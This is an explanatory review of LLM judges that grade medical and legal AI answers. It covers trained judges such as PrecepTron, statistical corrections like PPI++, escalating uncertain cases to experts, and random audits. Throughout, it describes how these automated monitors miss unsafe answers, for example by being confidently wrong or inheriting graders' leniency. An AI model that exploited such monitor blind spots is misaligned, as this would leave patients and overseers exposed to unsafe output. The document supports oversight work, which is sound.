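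Balancing made a large difference on the consultation notes. Buckley and colleagues used a version of kappa that penalizes each disagreement in proportion to the square of its size. Kappa averaged 0.72 over three training runs with balancing and 0.51 without it. The untrained model had a kappa of 0.54, so training on unbalanced scores brought no gain by this measure. The difference was barely visible in plain agreement, which was 79% with balancing and 77% without.

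On the other four tasks, balancing changed average kappa by no more than 0.02, and on three of them it lowered agreement by two to four points. Balancing is therefore better seen as protection against a failure that affects some tasks than as a general improvement. It also repeats the same five poor answers, which doesn't expose the judge to new kinds of poor answer. Buckley and colleagues advise collecting answers from both weak and strong models, and suggest starting with 50 to 100 scored answers.

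### What the training changed

PrecepTron trained on 2 to 46 cases per task, usually with several answers to each case. The table shows agreement with the physicians' scores on other cases, with kappa in brackets.

| Task | Qwen3-32B, untrained | PrecepTron | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Physicians with each other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published cases | 82% (0.55) | 92% (0.71) | 87% (0.65) | 74% (0.56) | 83% (0.62) | 92% (0.68) |
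| Landmark cases | 46% (0.62) | 61% (0.80) | 30% (0.54) | 28% (0.48) | 68% (0.80) | 67% (0.92) |
| Management cases | 72% (0.75) | 80% (0.78) | 71% (0.86) | 84% (0.88) | 80% (0.88) | 95% (0.90) |
| Consultation notes | 76% (0.54) | 81% (0.80) | 75% (0.58) | 82% (0.81) | 78% (0.71) | 77% (0.83) |
| Emergency cases | 87% (0.68) | 91% (0.60) | 87% (0.72) | 91% (0.77) | 86% (0.73) | 88% (0.66) |

Agreement rose on every task. The largest gain was on the landmark cases, from 46% to 61%, after training on 93 answers to two cases. The test answers were about four other cases, so PrecepTron probably gained little from any medical facts in its training examples and mainly learned how these physicians award the 19 points. This would also explain how it beat GPT-5, which presumably knows more medicine. Gemini did even better without such training, so a hospital should compare several untrained judges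 before training one.

On three tasks, PrecepTron agreed with physicians' scores at least as closely as the physicians agreed with each other, but this comparison favours the judge, as it did with the Japanese version of HealthBench. PrecepTron was compared with a final or average physician score, while individual physicians were compared with each other. The landmark results also come from only four test cases and the management results from only three, so both could change considerably with other cases.

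On the emergency cases, agreement rose from 87% to 91%, but kappa fell from 0.68 to 0.60, below all three large models. Plain agreement counts a two-point error and a five-point error the same, while this version of kappa penalises the five-point error about six times as much. PrecepTron may therefore have made fewer but larger errors after training. That would be worse for a safety check, where giving full marks to a list that lacks the right diagnosis is worse than being slightly too strict.

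Prompting Qwen3-32B with physicians' scores did not reliably achieve the same gains. When Buckley and colleagues put five scored examples in the prompt, agreement on the consultation notes fell from 76% to 67%. An automated search for a better prompt lowered agreement on the management cases from 72% to 63%. Five examples contain much less information than the full training set, but the search used the same training cases as PrecepTron. Other models may benefit more from examples. In radiology, *Towards Better Aligned LLM Judges for Radiology Report Evaluation* (Bologna, Wilkens and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4.1 mini, a commercial model of undisclosed size, and found that ten scored examples raised the correlation between its scores and experts' scores from 0.445 to 0.490.

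### A judge that copies its panel

Buckley and colleagues used PrecepTron to regrade the answers from five published studies, and it reproduced the studies' main findings, including that OpenAI's o1 model diagnosed emergency patients about as well as physicians did. This shows that the judge can apply the original graders' standard to many answers, but it doesn't confirm that the standard was right. Buckley and colleagues acknowledge that PrecepTron inherits its panel's preferences and biases.

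One bias PrecepTron may have inherited from the physicians is leniency. The physicians gave answers to the published cases an average of 88% of the available points, while the three large models gave between 71% and 80%. PrecepTron later gave an answer that missed the diagnosis the full score of 5, which is supposed to mean that the list includes the correct diagnosis. GPT-5 had seen only the first few words about a 70-year-old woman with a racing heart and fatigue, and it suggested an overactive thyroid and two heart rhythm disorders. She had an abnormal passage between her gullet and the sac around her heart, a life-threatening complication of an earlier heart procedure. Buckley and colleagues call the score a borderline verdict that may reflect the physicians' lenient grading.

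An answer can also score high while missing the diagnosis if the rubric mainly rewards reasoning. Buckley and colleagues list four landmark cases in which GPT-5 was given only the opening lines and PrecepTron awarded it at least 80% of the points. In three of them, GPT-5's list of three possible diagnoses didn't include the correct one. One patient had infective endocarditis, a dangerous infection of the heart, but GPT-5 listed two joint diseases with eye symptoms and an inflammation of the arteries. No physician graded these answers, so it isn't clear how much the high scores were due to the rubric and how much to the judge.

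A trained judge also depends on which physicians supplied its scores. In *ClinConsensus*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 8B on 52,209 physician decisions about whether answers to Chinese medical cases met written criteria. They tested it on answers from 11 models that had not supplied any training answers. The table compares each judge with two groups of physicians, using macro F1 as in the HealthBench comparison.

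| Judge | Group of mostly junior physicians | Group of senior physicians |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.779 | 0.738 |
| Qwen3 8B, untrained | 0.782 | 0.771 |
| Qwen3 8B, trained | 0.844 | 0.808 |

Training brought the small judge's scores closer to those of both the junior and senior physicians, but agreement with the junior physicians improved more. The judge may have learned more of their standard than of the senior physicians'. GPT-5.1 was stricter than both groups, crediting 37% of the criteria while the physicians credited 51% and 54%. All the criteria had equal weight, so failing to send a patient to hospital could lower the score no more than a fault in communication. Zheng and colleagues therefore warn that these scores can't replace a full safety audit.

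A judge trained on one kind of score may not predict another kind well. Bologna and colleagues trained Qwen3 30B on experts' overall scores for radiology reports. On new reports from the same dataset, its rank correlation with the experts was 0.578, compared with 0.463 for the best untrained judge given no examples and 0.490 for GPT-4.1 mini given ten examples. On a second dataset, where experts had counted errors instead of giving an overall score, the trained model's correlation was 0.185, while an untrained GPT-4.1 mini reached 0.371.

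Trained judges can also become outdated. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (2025) reports that most of them have trouble judging answers from models newer than those in their training data. A hospital that changes its rubric or the model it checks would need new expert scores to retest the judge. It could also use those scores to correct the judge's results statistically, without retraining it.

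### A narrow task with written rules

Physicians can also convey their standard in writing. Collaco, Wood and colleagues (2026), in *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge*, used this approach for a Mayo Clinic assistant that answers patients' questions before and after surgery. Their judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash, a commercial model of undisclosed size, which they prompted but did not train, so the results are not evidence about small judges.

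The judge was prompted to decide first whether the question was within the assistant's scope. It then checked whether the answer was accurate, relevant and safe if the question was in scope, or whether the assistant had declined to answer or redirected the patient if it wasn't. Two physicians had independently sorted the same 1,285 replies into the resulting four categories and settled their disagreements.

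| Patient's message | Assistant's reply | Replies, according to physicians | Judge chose the same category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within scope | Sound | 884 | 94.1% |
| Within scope | Faulty | 324 | 90.7% |
| Outside scope | Declined or redirected | 44 | 95.5% |
| Outside scope | Answered anyway | 33 | 84.9% |

The judge agreed with the physicians on 93.1% of replies, with a kappa of 0.852. It caught 322 of the 357 faulty replies, a sensitivity of 90%, and flagged 50 of the 928 sound ones, a false-alarm rate of 5%. The paper uses "sensitivity" for the share of sound replies that the judge passed, which was 94.6%.

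Good grading was easier because the questions covered a limited range of care and the judge received the clinic's approved guidance. If a patient asked when to stop taking warfarin before an operation, the judge could compare the reply with the guidance instead of relying on memory. The prompt also included examples and rules for borderline cases, such as questions about wounds or medicines. Two physicians had tested the assistant with 132 invented questions, and the team revised the prompt where the judge's verdicts differed from the physicians'.

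These aids probably explain why prompting worked here but not with Qwen3-32B. The judge had to choose among four defined categories, while PrecepTron had to learn how many points a partly explained diagnosis deserves. The models themselves could also explain the difference, since neither study tested the other's judge on its own task.

Collaco and colleagues used the same model for the assistant and the judge, so the two could share gaps in knowledge. The physicians' faulty category covered incomplete answers and unnecessary advice to seek emergency care as well as dangerous errors, and the agreement figures don't separate them. The 35 faulty replies that the judge passed could therefore range from vague advice to harmful instructions.

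### What a score cannot teach

PrecepTron trained only on physicians' scores, which show how severely the physicians marked an answer but not why. Suppose physicians give 1 point out of 5 to an answer recommending ibuprofen to a patient on warfarin. A judge trained on this score might learn to mark similar answers down. But the score doesn't show that naproxen, another painkiller, also raises the risk of bleeding, or that a different pair of drugs is dangerous together.

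A few dozen cases cover very little of medicine, so a judge that lacks a fact before training will usually still lack it afterwards. Further medical training does not reliably fix this either, and it made MedGemma worse at checking an agent's orders. A reference answer or approved guidance can supply the missing fact, as it did for the judge used on questions about surgery.

A judge can learn a task closer to a safety check from texts with planted errors. In *Toward expert-level medical text validation with language models*, Aali, Bikia and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write sound and faulty medical texts with four levels of risk. GPT-4o then graded the texts, and the researchers kept those whose grades closely matched the intended risk. They trained three small judges on these texts without any physicians' scores, then tested the judges on 840 other texts that physicians had graded. The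 table shows how often the judges flagged unsafe and safe texts.

| Judge | Sensitivity before training | Sensitivity after training | False-alarm rate before training | False-alarm rate after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 9% | 92% | 4% | 44% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67% | 79% | 35% | 21% |
| Qwen3 4B | 86% | 84% | 36% | 25% |

Llama 3.1 8B improved on both measures. Llama 3.2 3B became much better at separating unsafe texts from safe ones, but it flagged nearly half of the safe texts. Qwen3 4B flagged fewer safe texts but caught slightly fewer unsafe ones.

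In most tasks, the judge had a source document to compare with the text, so these results mainly show that training can improve checking against a source. The test set also contained far more errors than ordinary use would produce. If 5% of texts were unsafe, only about 15% of the texts flagged by the trained Qwen3 4B would actually be unsafe, and it would miss about one in six unsafe texts.

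## Correcting a judge's results with a sample graded by experts

A hospital can estimate how often its system gives unsafe answers even if its judge is often wrong. Experts grade a random sample of the answers, which shows how often the judge misses an unsafe answer and how often it flags a safe one. The hospital can then use these two error rates and the share of answers the judge flags to estimate the share that are unsafe. Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for disease screening, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to language models.

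### From the flagged rate to the true rate

The correction uses specificity, the share of sound answers that the judge passes, which is 1 minus the false-alarm rate. If a share x of the answers is unsafe, the formula from Collot and colleagues gives the share that the judge flags:

flagged rate = sensitivity · x + (1 − specificity) · (1 − x)

Solving for x gives the true rate:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

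In the first physician review in *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting*, GPT-5.4-nano, a commercial model of undisclosed size, had a sensitivity of roughly 1.00 and a specificity of roughly 0.60, and it flagged roughly 44% of answers as unsafe. The correction gives a true rate of (0.44 + 0.60 − 1) / (1.00 + 0.60 − 1) = 0.04 / 0.60, or about 6.7%. The physicians also found 6.7% unsafe, but this agreement does not test the formula, because the sensitivity and specificity were calculated from the same answers. The correction becomes useful when the judge grades thousands of answers that no physician has read.

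The denominator is the judge's sensitivity minus its false-alarm rate, known as Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge that flags sound and unsafe answers equally often. Because the formula divides by J, a small J magnifies errors in the other figures. An error of 3 percentage points in the flagged rate becomes 5 points in the estimate when J is 0.6, and 30 points when J is 0.1.

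### Why the sample must resemble the new answers

Suppose the same judge flags 50% of a new batch. With a specificity of 0.60, the estimated share of unsafe answers is 0.10 / 0.60, or 17%. But if the new questions are simpler and the judge now passes 70% of sound answers, the correct estimate is 0.20 / 0.70, or 29%. A hospital couldn't detect this change from the judge's verdicts alone, and if it kept using the old specificity, it would greatly underestimate the share of unsafe answers.

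Chance can cause an error of similar size. The sample of 120 answers included about 112 sound ones, so the true specificity could plausibly be anywhere from 0.51 to 0.69. For the new batch, this range gives estimates from 2% to 28%. A corrected rate therefore needs an interval that accounts for the uncertainty in the expert sample. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) calculates such an interval by repeating the correction 10,000 times with randomly redrawn data. The paper used GPT-5.4 to decide whether pairs of comments on scientific papers were similar. It used 164 graded pairs to correct the results for 65,704, on the stated assumption that the judge's error rates were the same throughout.

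That assumption fails for GPT-5.4-nano. With the ordinary prompt, it flagged 81% of Gemini 3.5 Flash's answers but only 12% of Grok 4.3's. A judge with a sensitivity of 1.00 and a false-alarm rate of 40% would have flagged at least 40% of Grok's answers, so the formula gives Grok an impossible failure rate of −47%. A user can tell from a negative result that something has changed, but an estimate of 17% instead of 29% looks reasonable.

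Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested what happens when a developer measures a judge's errors on one system and uses them to correct the results for another. Two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, including 1,101 in law and 717 in biology. A small judge, Gemma 4 31B, read each model's reasoning without the final letter and decided whether it led to the right answer. Fiedler used the answer key, which the judge did not have, in place of expert grades. Fiedler measured the judge's errors on a third of the questions and tested the correction on the rest.

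| Share of Gemma 3 12B's answers that were wrong | Law | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| True share | 67% | 23% |
| Judge's uncorrected figure | 52% | 33% |
| Formula, with error rates from Qwen's answers | 76% | 58% |
| Formula, with error rates from Gemma 3's own answers | 74% | 43% |

In biology, the borrowed correction made the results worse. The judge flagged only 2.5% of Qwen's correct answers but 25% of Gemma 3's, so the formula counted many false alarms on Gemma 3's answers as real errors. Gemma 3 was 5 points more accurate than Qwen, but the corrected figures put it 22 points behind, and the 95% interval for the difference excluded zero.

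Measuring the judge's error rates on Gemma 3's own answers didn't fix the correction in biology, because J was only 0.18. Based on those rates, the judge should have flagged about 30% of the test answers, but it flagged 33%. The correction divides this gap by J, which moved the estimate about 20 points from the truth, and the 95% interval ran from 0% to 100%. Fiedler recommends reporting J for every system tested and making weaker claims when it is low. A hospital comparing two chatbots should therefore have experts grade a sample of answers from each.

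The correction also depends on the quality of the human grades. *Med-HEAL* (Liao, Franco and colleagues, 2026) includes grades that could be used for such a correction in medicine. GPT-4o, given reference answers, judged 962 answers by BioMistral 7B to questions about patients' discharge summaries and accepted 63.8% of them. Three medical students graded a random 100 of these answers, and the researchers compared GPT-4o's verdicts with the students' majority verdicts. The students agreed poorly with one another (kappa 0.287), mainly because one of them, a first-year student, was much stricter than the others. A correction can only adjust the judge's figure to match the graders' standard, so it can't remove an error that most of the graders share. GPT-4o also graded four other models in the study, and its error rates on BioMistral's answers may not apply to theirs.

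### How many dangerous answers the sample needs

A perfect record on a few dangerous answers is weak evidence of high sensitivity. If a judge catches each dangerous answer with probability s, independently of the others, it will catch all n of them with probability sⁿ. To find the lowest sensitivity that fits a perfect record reasonably well, set this probability to 5%:

sⁿ = 0.05, so s = 0.05^(1/n)

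For n = 8, s is about 0.69. A judge with a lower sensitivity would have less than a 5% chance of catching all 8, so a perfect result shows only that the sensitivity is above about 69%, with 95% confidence.

The same equation gives the sample needed for a stronger claim. To show that sensitivity is above 95%, n must be large enough that 0.95ⁿ is at most 0.05:

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 = 58.4

The judge must therefore catch 59 dangerous answers without a miss. If it misses one, the requirement rises to 93 dangerous answers.

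If 2% of ordinary answers are dangerous, experts would have to grade about 2,950 answers to find 59 dangerous ones. With three experts, the median number in healthcare studies that use them, each would grade nearly 1,000. A hospital can reduce the work by choosing questions that tend to produce dangerous answers, as long as the dangers resemble those in ordinary use. Choosing answers by the judge's verdicts skews the results unless the hospital adjusts for it. For example, if experts graded only flagged answers, the judge's sensitivity would always appear to be 100%.

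The sound answers in the sample usually matter more than the dangerous ones for estimating how often a system fails. In the example with 44% flagged, lowering the sensitivity from 1.00 to 0.90 changes the estimate from 6.7% to 8%, while raising the specificity from 0.60 to 0.70 changes it to 20%. Specificity has the larger effect because most of the answers are sound, so a small change in the false-alarm rate affects many of them. A sample can therefore be large enough to estimate the failure rate but contain too few dangerous answers to show that the judge catches them.

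### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, corrects the average directly, without estimating sensitivity or specificity. Experts grade a random sample from the batch in question. Counting an unsafe verdict as 1 and a sound verdict as 0, the estimate is:

estimate = judge's average on all answers + average of (expert's verdict − judge's verdict) on the sample

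Suppose the judge flags 50% of 5,000 answers as unsafe. In a random sample of 200, it flags 98 (49%), while experts find 30 unsafe (15%). The judge's rate in the sample is 49% − 15% = 34 points too high, so the corrected estimate for all 5,000 answers is 50% − 34 points = 16% unsafe.

This estimate is right on average however poor the judge is, because the judge's average error on a random sample differs from its average error on the whole batch only by chance. But a poor judge can make the estimate less precise than one based on the experts' grades alone. In this example, the standard error is about 3.4 points, compared with 2.5 for the share of the 200 answers that the experts found unsafe, so the hospital would do better to use the experts' grades alone.

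An improved version, PPI++, avoids this by giving the judge a weight λ:

estimate = experts' average on the sample + λ · (judge's average on all answers − judge's average on the sample)

Setting λ to 1 gives the original method, and setting it to 0 uses only the experts' grades. The method sets λ to the value that makes the estimate as precise as possible. Here λ is about 0.3, so the estimate is 15% + 0.3 · 1 percentage point, or 15.3%.

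How much expert work a judge saves depends on its error rates and on how common failures are. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for the large-sample precision of estimates that combine expert grades with a judge's verdicts. The table uses this formula to show how many expert grades alone would give an estimate as precise as 200 expert grades combined with the judge's verdicts on another 5,000 answers.

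| Judge | 15% of answers unsafe | 1% of answers unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity 100%, false-alarm rate 40% | 240 | 200 |
| Sensitivity 85%, false-alarm rate 3% | 550 | 240 |

The second judge has the same error rates as Gemma 3 27B had on clinical agents' runs. It would save a lot of work on a system that fails often but little on one that rarely fails. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) cites a related result that corrections like these can reduce the number of expert grades needed by at most half if a judge is only as accurate as the model it grades. A small judge that checks a much stronger model may well be in this position.

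PPI++ was the most reliable method in Fiedler's tests. With labels from Gemma 3's own answers, it estimated that 64% of the law answers and 20% of the biology answers were wrong, close to the true 67% and 23%. When comparing the two models in biology, it correctly ranked Gemma 3 higher but estimated the gap at 13 points instead of 5. PPI++ was also more precise than the older formula in the simulations in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026), especially with weak judges. Its main drawback is that every new system needs its own expert-graded sample.

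### Constrained maximum likelihood

Shen and colleagues propose a method that estimates the failure rate, the judge's sensitivity and its false-alarm rate together. An answer graded by both the expert and the judge falls into one of four groups: unsafe and flagged, unsafe and passed, sound and flagged, or sound and passed. The three rates determine how likely each group is and how often the judge can be expected to flag answers that no expert has graded. The method uses maximum likelihood to find the rates that make all the observed counts most probable.

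With few expert grades, this calculation can produce implausible error rates for the judge. Shen and colleagues therefore restrict the sensitivity and the false-alarm rate to ranges based on the expert sample. Each range is a 75% credible interval, which has a 75% probability of containing the true rate, given the sample and no earlier information. For example, if the judge caught 8 of 8 unsafe answers, its sensitivity would be restricted to between about 79% and 99%. The range narrows as experts grade more answers. This restriction makes the estimate vary less from sample to sample, but biases it somewhat if the true rate is outside the range.

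A second version sorts the answers into three equal groups by the judge's confidence and makes a separate estimate for each. It calculates confidence from the probabilities the model assigns to its possible outputs. A hospital running an open-weight judge on its own machine can read these probabilities directly. Experts then grade more answers from the groups with lower confidence.

The table shows how far each version reduced the mean squared error compared with rival methods, including PPI++.

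| What the researchers estimated | Judge | Constrained method | Version with confidence groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors by Qwen 2.5 0.5B in classifying toxic comments | Llama 3.1 8B | up to about 9% | up to about 23% |
| Unsafe answers by Alpaca 7B | Llama 3.3 70B | about 9% | over 30% |

The first judge is small and the second is large. The gains were largest when there were few expert grades. Squared error is roughly inversely proportional to the number of grades, so a 9% reduction gives 100 grades the accuracy of about 110, and a 30% reduction gives them the accuracy of about 143. This is useful where an expert's time is expensive, but neither dataset was medical or legal.

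The correction can be very inaccurate when failures are rare. Shen and colleagues simulated a system that failed 1% of the time and a judge with a sensitivity of 99% and a false-alarm rate of 1%. With 100 expert grades and 10,000 more verdicts from the judge, the corrected estimate averaged 1.8%, but its root-mean-square error was nearly 8 percentage points. The expert grades alone and the judge's uncorrected figure of 2% would each have had an error of about 1 point. A few very bad estimates probably account for most of the error, since more than a third of such expert samples contain no failures and so provide no information about sensitivity. When the failure rate was 2%, the error was only about 1.2 points. A hospital that expects very few dangerous answers should therefore compare any corrected figure with the experts' own count.

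### A corrected rate does not identify the dangerous answers

All these methods estimate how many answers are unsafe, but none changes the verdict on any individual answer. Suppose a judge with a sensitivity of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 10% flags 170 of 1,000 answers. The corrected rate of unsafe answers is (0.17 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10), or 10%, which is about 100 answers. About 80 of them are among the 170 the judge flagged, and the other 20 are among the 830 it passed.

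A hospital or law firm can use the corrected rate to decide whether a system is safe enough to release or whether a new version is better than the old one. But it doesn't protect the patients or clients who receive the 20 unsafe answers that the judge passed. Experts who read the passed answers in random order would find about one unsafe answer in every 42.

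## Sending uncertain cases to experts

Experts who read answers the judge has passed in random order spend most of their time on safe ones. A hospital or law firm could instead let the judge decide the easy cases and send the rest to experts, a practice known as escalation. Kellogg, Ye and colleagues (2025) recommend a version of this for healthcare in *Large language models require a new form of oversight*. Automated judges would screen a model's output often and cheaply, and people would review the cases the judges flag. The judges would also need validation and oversight.

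Sending uncertain cases to experts saves work only if some signal identifies the cases the judge is likely to get wrong. The judges that checked answers to patients for completeness gave no such signal. DeLucia and colleagues found that clinicians would have to read about 90% of all answers to catch 90% of the incomplete ones.

### Judge from memory, search, or abstain

Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, tested a more careful design with four small judges. Each judge received a question and a model's answer, with no reference answer, and decided whether the answer was true or false. The procedure has three steps:

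1. The judge decides from memory. If its uncertainty is below a first threshold, the verdict stands.
2. If not, a program searches the web for the question and adds the top three results to the prompt. The judge decides again, and the new verdict stands if its uncertainty is below a second threshold.
3. If the judge is still too uncertain, it abstains and the case goes to a person.

The program calculates uncertainty from the probability p that the judge assigns to the word "True" at the point where it gives its verdict:

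U = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

U is 0 when p is 0 or 1 and about 0.69 when p is 0.5. Suppose a judge is given the claim that a dismissed German worker has three months to sue, and it assigns "True" a probability of 60%. U is then 0.67, so the program runs a search. If the results mention the three-week rule, the probability of "True" might fall to 5%. U would then be 0.20, low enough for the program to accept the verdict "False". If the results only cover other countries, U may stay high, and the program then sends the question to a lawyer.

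### How labelled answers set the thresholds

The user chooses the highest acceptable error rate among the verdicts that stand, such as 20%. The program then tries many pairs of thresholds on a calibration sample of answers already known to be right or wrong. For each pair, it counts the verdicts that would stand and the errors among them, and calculates an upper limit for the true error rate with 95% confidence. Among the pairs with an upper limit of at most 20%, it keeps the one that lets the most verdicts stand.

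For example, if 400 verdicts would stand and 60 of them are wrong, the observed error rate is 15% and the upper limit is about 18%, so this pair is acceptable. A looser pair might let 500 verdicts stand, 90 of them wrong. Its observed error rate of 18% is also below 20%, but its upper limit is about 21%, so the program rejects it.

This guarantees, with 95% confidence, that no more than 20% of the verdicts that stand will be wrong. It assumes that new cases come from the same mix as the calibration sample. A new judge, answering model or kind of question requires a new sample. Search results also change over time. In the one test of this, Badshah and colleagues repeated the searches three months later and got many different pages, but the error rates stayed within the limits.

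The paper acknowledges that its guarantee is valid only for a pair of thresholds fixed in advance. The program instead picks the best of many pairs, and that pair's low error count may be partly luck. A stricter calculation corrects for this, but on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts, it cut the share of verdicts that Qwen3 8B could decide from 74% to 30%. The paper's main results use the uncorrected version.

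### How much the small judges could decide

The researchers used 2,000 questions from each of four general-knowledge datasets, half for calibration and half for testing, and repeated the random split 100 times. Average error rates stayed within the chosen limit for every combination of judge, answering model and dataset. The table shows the share of answers from Qwen3 8B that each judge could decide without a person.

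| Judge | TriviaQA, 20% error limit | HotpotQA, 20% error limit | TriviaQA, 5% error limit | HotpotQA, 5% error limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 91% | 14% | 3% | 0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 100% | 74% | 12% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | 85% | 13% | 1% |
| Qwen3 14B | 100% | 86% | 21% | 2% |

A weak judge can therefore meet the same error limit as a stronger one, but it leaves more answers for people to review. At a 5% limit, which is still generous for medical advice, no judge could decide more than 21% of the answers in any dataset. When a stronger model, Llama 3.1 70B, wrote the HotpotQA answers, the best judge could decide only 53% of them at the 20% limit. A hospital that uses a small judge to check a much larger model should expect to send many cases to experts.

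At the 20% limit, Qwen3 8B could decide 5% of the HotpotQA answers from memory alone and 74% when it could search. The wording of the prompt seems to have contributed to this gain, although the paper credits the retrieved evidence. With the search prompt but no search results, the judge could decide 57%. Asking it to check its own first verdict raised the share only from 5% to 7%.

A web search would also send the patient's or client's question to an outside company, which undermines the main reason for running a small judge in house. A local library of guidelines or statutes would avoid this, but Badshah and colleagues did not test one. They also used no human reviewers. They set aside the cases where the judge abstained, and another small model, Qwen 2.5 7B, produced the main calibration labels by comparing answers with an answer key.

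A limit on the overall error rate does not protect against rare dangerous answers, because a judge that confidently passes every answer can still stay within the limit. A hospital would need to limit the share of dangerous answers among those the judge passes.

### Which signals should trigger a review?

The simplest signal is the judge's statement that it is unsure. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026) tested how often judges use it. Ten physicians and nine automated judges graded models' answers to 3,800 German medical questions as correct or incorrect, and could abstain if they lacked the expertise. The table shows agreement with the physicians' majority verdict and how often each grader abstained on the questions that physicians rated easiest and hardest.

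| Grader | Cohen's kappa | Abstained, easiest questions | Abstained, hardest questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 0.71 | 2.7% | 13.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash (size undisclosed) | 0.69 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini (size undisclosed) | 0.62 | 0% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.56 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.44 | 4.9% | 3.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.33 | 5.3% | 7.5% |

Physicians abstained about five times as often on the hardest questions as on the easiest. The two best judges never abstained, and Gemma 3 27B almost never did. The two smallest judges abstained more often, but Qwen3 4B did so slightly less on hard questions than on easy ones. A hospital that sent experts only the cases on which its judge abstained would therefore get few useful referrals from any of these models.

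The probabilities a judge assigns to its verdicts are more informative than what it writes about its confidence, because they vary even when it never writes that it is unsure. Training can improve this signal. When Badshah and colleagues used low-rank adaptation to train Qwen3 8B to predict whether its own verdicts were right, the share of HotpotQA answers it could judge within a 10% error limit rose from 4% to 44%.

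Disagreement between two judges is another possible signal that a case needs expert review, but it depends on the judges making different mistakes. Suppose each judge misses 30% of dangerous answers. If their errors are independent, both will miss 9% of them. With the error correlation of 0.39 that Kohli measured on a general language task, both will miss about 17%, and checking for disagreement will not send those answers to an expert.

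A single judge can also change its preference when the order of two answers is reversed. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends showing a judge each pair in both orders, and declaring a tie or sending the pair to a person if the preference changes. For the judges of German discharge summaries, this would have affected between 17% and 34% of pairs. This check would not catch a mistake that the judge makes in both orders.

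A program can apply fixed rules to escalate cases regardless of the judge's assessment. It can escalate every legal draft that cites a provision missing from the statute book, or every drug order without the required laboratory check. Ghafouri's rule-based checker always caught missing laboratory checks. But somebody must anticipate each type of error and write a rule for it.

A hospital can also escalate by topic, for example by sending every answer about blood thinners or overdoses to a clinician, whatever the judge decides. *A Multi-Domain Red Teaming Framework for Safety, Robustness, and Fairness Evaluation* (2026) justifies such caution on the grounds that a single missed urgent referral can outweigh many correct answers. Escalating by topic takes a lot of expert time, because most answers on a dangerous topic may be fine. It also misses dangers in questions that look routine, such as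 one about a sore knee from a patient whose chart lists warfarin.

### A judge that is sure and wrong

Signals that come from the judge itself may not show that an expert is needed when the judge has learned a false fact, because it may be as certain of that fact as of a true one. For instance, Qwen3 14B accepted the answer that Steve Carell voiced a character in the cartoon *SpongeBob SquarePants* and called this "a well-documented fact", although Johnny Depp voiced the character. The same judge wrongly confirmed that Chad's flag is plain green.

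Search results corrected both verdicts, but the researchers had run a search for every question to compare the two steps. In normal use, the program searches only if the judge is uncertain, so a judge that is confident enough in a false claim never receives the evidence against it.

Calibration limits how common such errors are, because they count toward the error limit when the thresholds are set, but it can't identify which confident verdicts are wrong. This helps explain why the judges could decide so few answers at the 5% limit. On the harder datasets, even their most confident verdicts often included too many errors for any threshold to meet that limit.

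The signals differ in how they would handle a judge that firmly believes the German deadline for challenging a dismissal is three months.

| Signal | Would a lawyer see the answer "three months"? |
|---|---|
| The judge's uncertainty | No, because the judge is sure |
| Disagreement with another judge | Only if the other judge rejects the answer |
| A fixed rule | Yes, if a program compares deadlines with a correct list |
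| Severity of the topic | Yes, if the firm sends every answer about dismissal deadlines to a lawyer |

### Two judges and a lawyer

LegalBenchmarks.ai, a project founded by the lawyer Anna Guo, used disagreement between judges to compare how well AI tools and lawyers draft contracts. HumanSignal's *How Legalbenchmarks.ai Built a Domain-Specific AI Benchmark* describes the method. HumanSignal sells the software the project used, so its favourable account calls for some caution.

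More than 40 legal experts helped to build the tasks. Two language models served as judges, and the team adjusted their prompts until the models' grades came closer to those of experts on a sample. Both models then graded every draft. To count as reliable, a draft had to follow the instructions, state the facts correctly and apply suitable legal principles and terms. When the judges disagreed, the software sent the draft to a legal expert, who saw the task and both judges' reasoning and made the final decision. Experts also spot-checked other drafts.

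LawNext's *AI tools match or exceed human lawyers in contract drafting benchmark study* (2025) covers 13 AI tools, 30 tasks and 450 drafts. Grading all the drafts by hand would have taken lawyers a lot of time. The best tool, Gemini 2.5 Pro, produced reliable drafts 73.3% of the time, and the best lawyer did so 70% of the time.

On 30 tasks, those figures correspond to 22 and 21 reliable drafts. If both judges had passed one faulty draft from Gemini, a lawyer would have reviewed it only if it was chosen for a spot check, and that one error would have created Gemini's lead. One such error would matter less in the comparison with the average lawyer, since lawyers as a group produced reliable drafts 56.7% of the time.

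HumanSignal does not name the judges, so the project isn't evidence about small models. It also doesn't report how often the judges disagreed or what the spot checks found. A law firm that wanted to copy the workflow would need both figures, because the disagreement rate determines how much work lawyers have to do, and the spot checks show how many faulty drafts both judges passed.

### A random audit of passed answers

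To find errors that no signal reveals, experts must also read some of the answers the judge passed. In *A Multi-Domain Red Teaming Framework*, human reviewers found failures that the automated evaluation had missed, especially where polished language hid a missing safety step or the wrong priorities.

The sample has to be random, because experts who choose answers that look suspicious are likely to skip the fluent and confident ones, which can contain such failures without looking suspicious.

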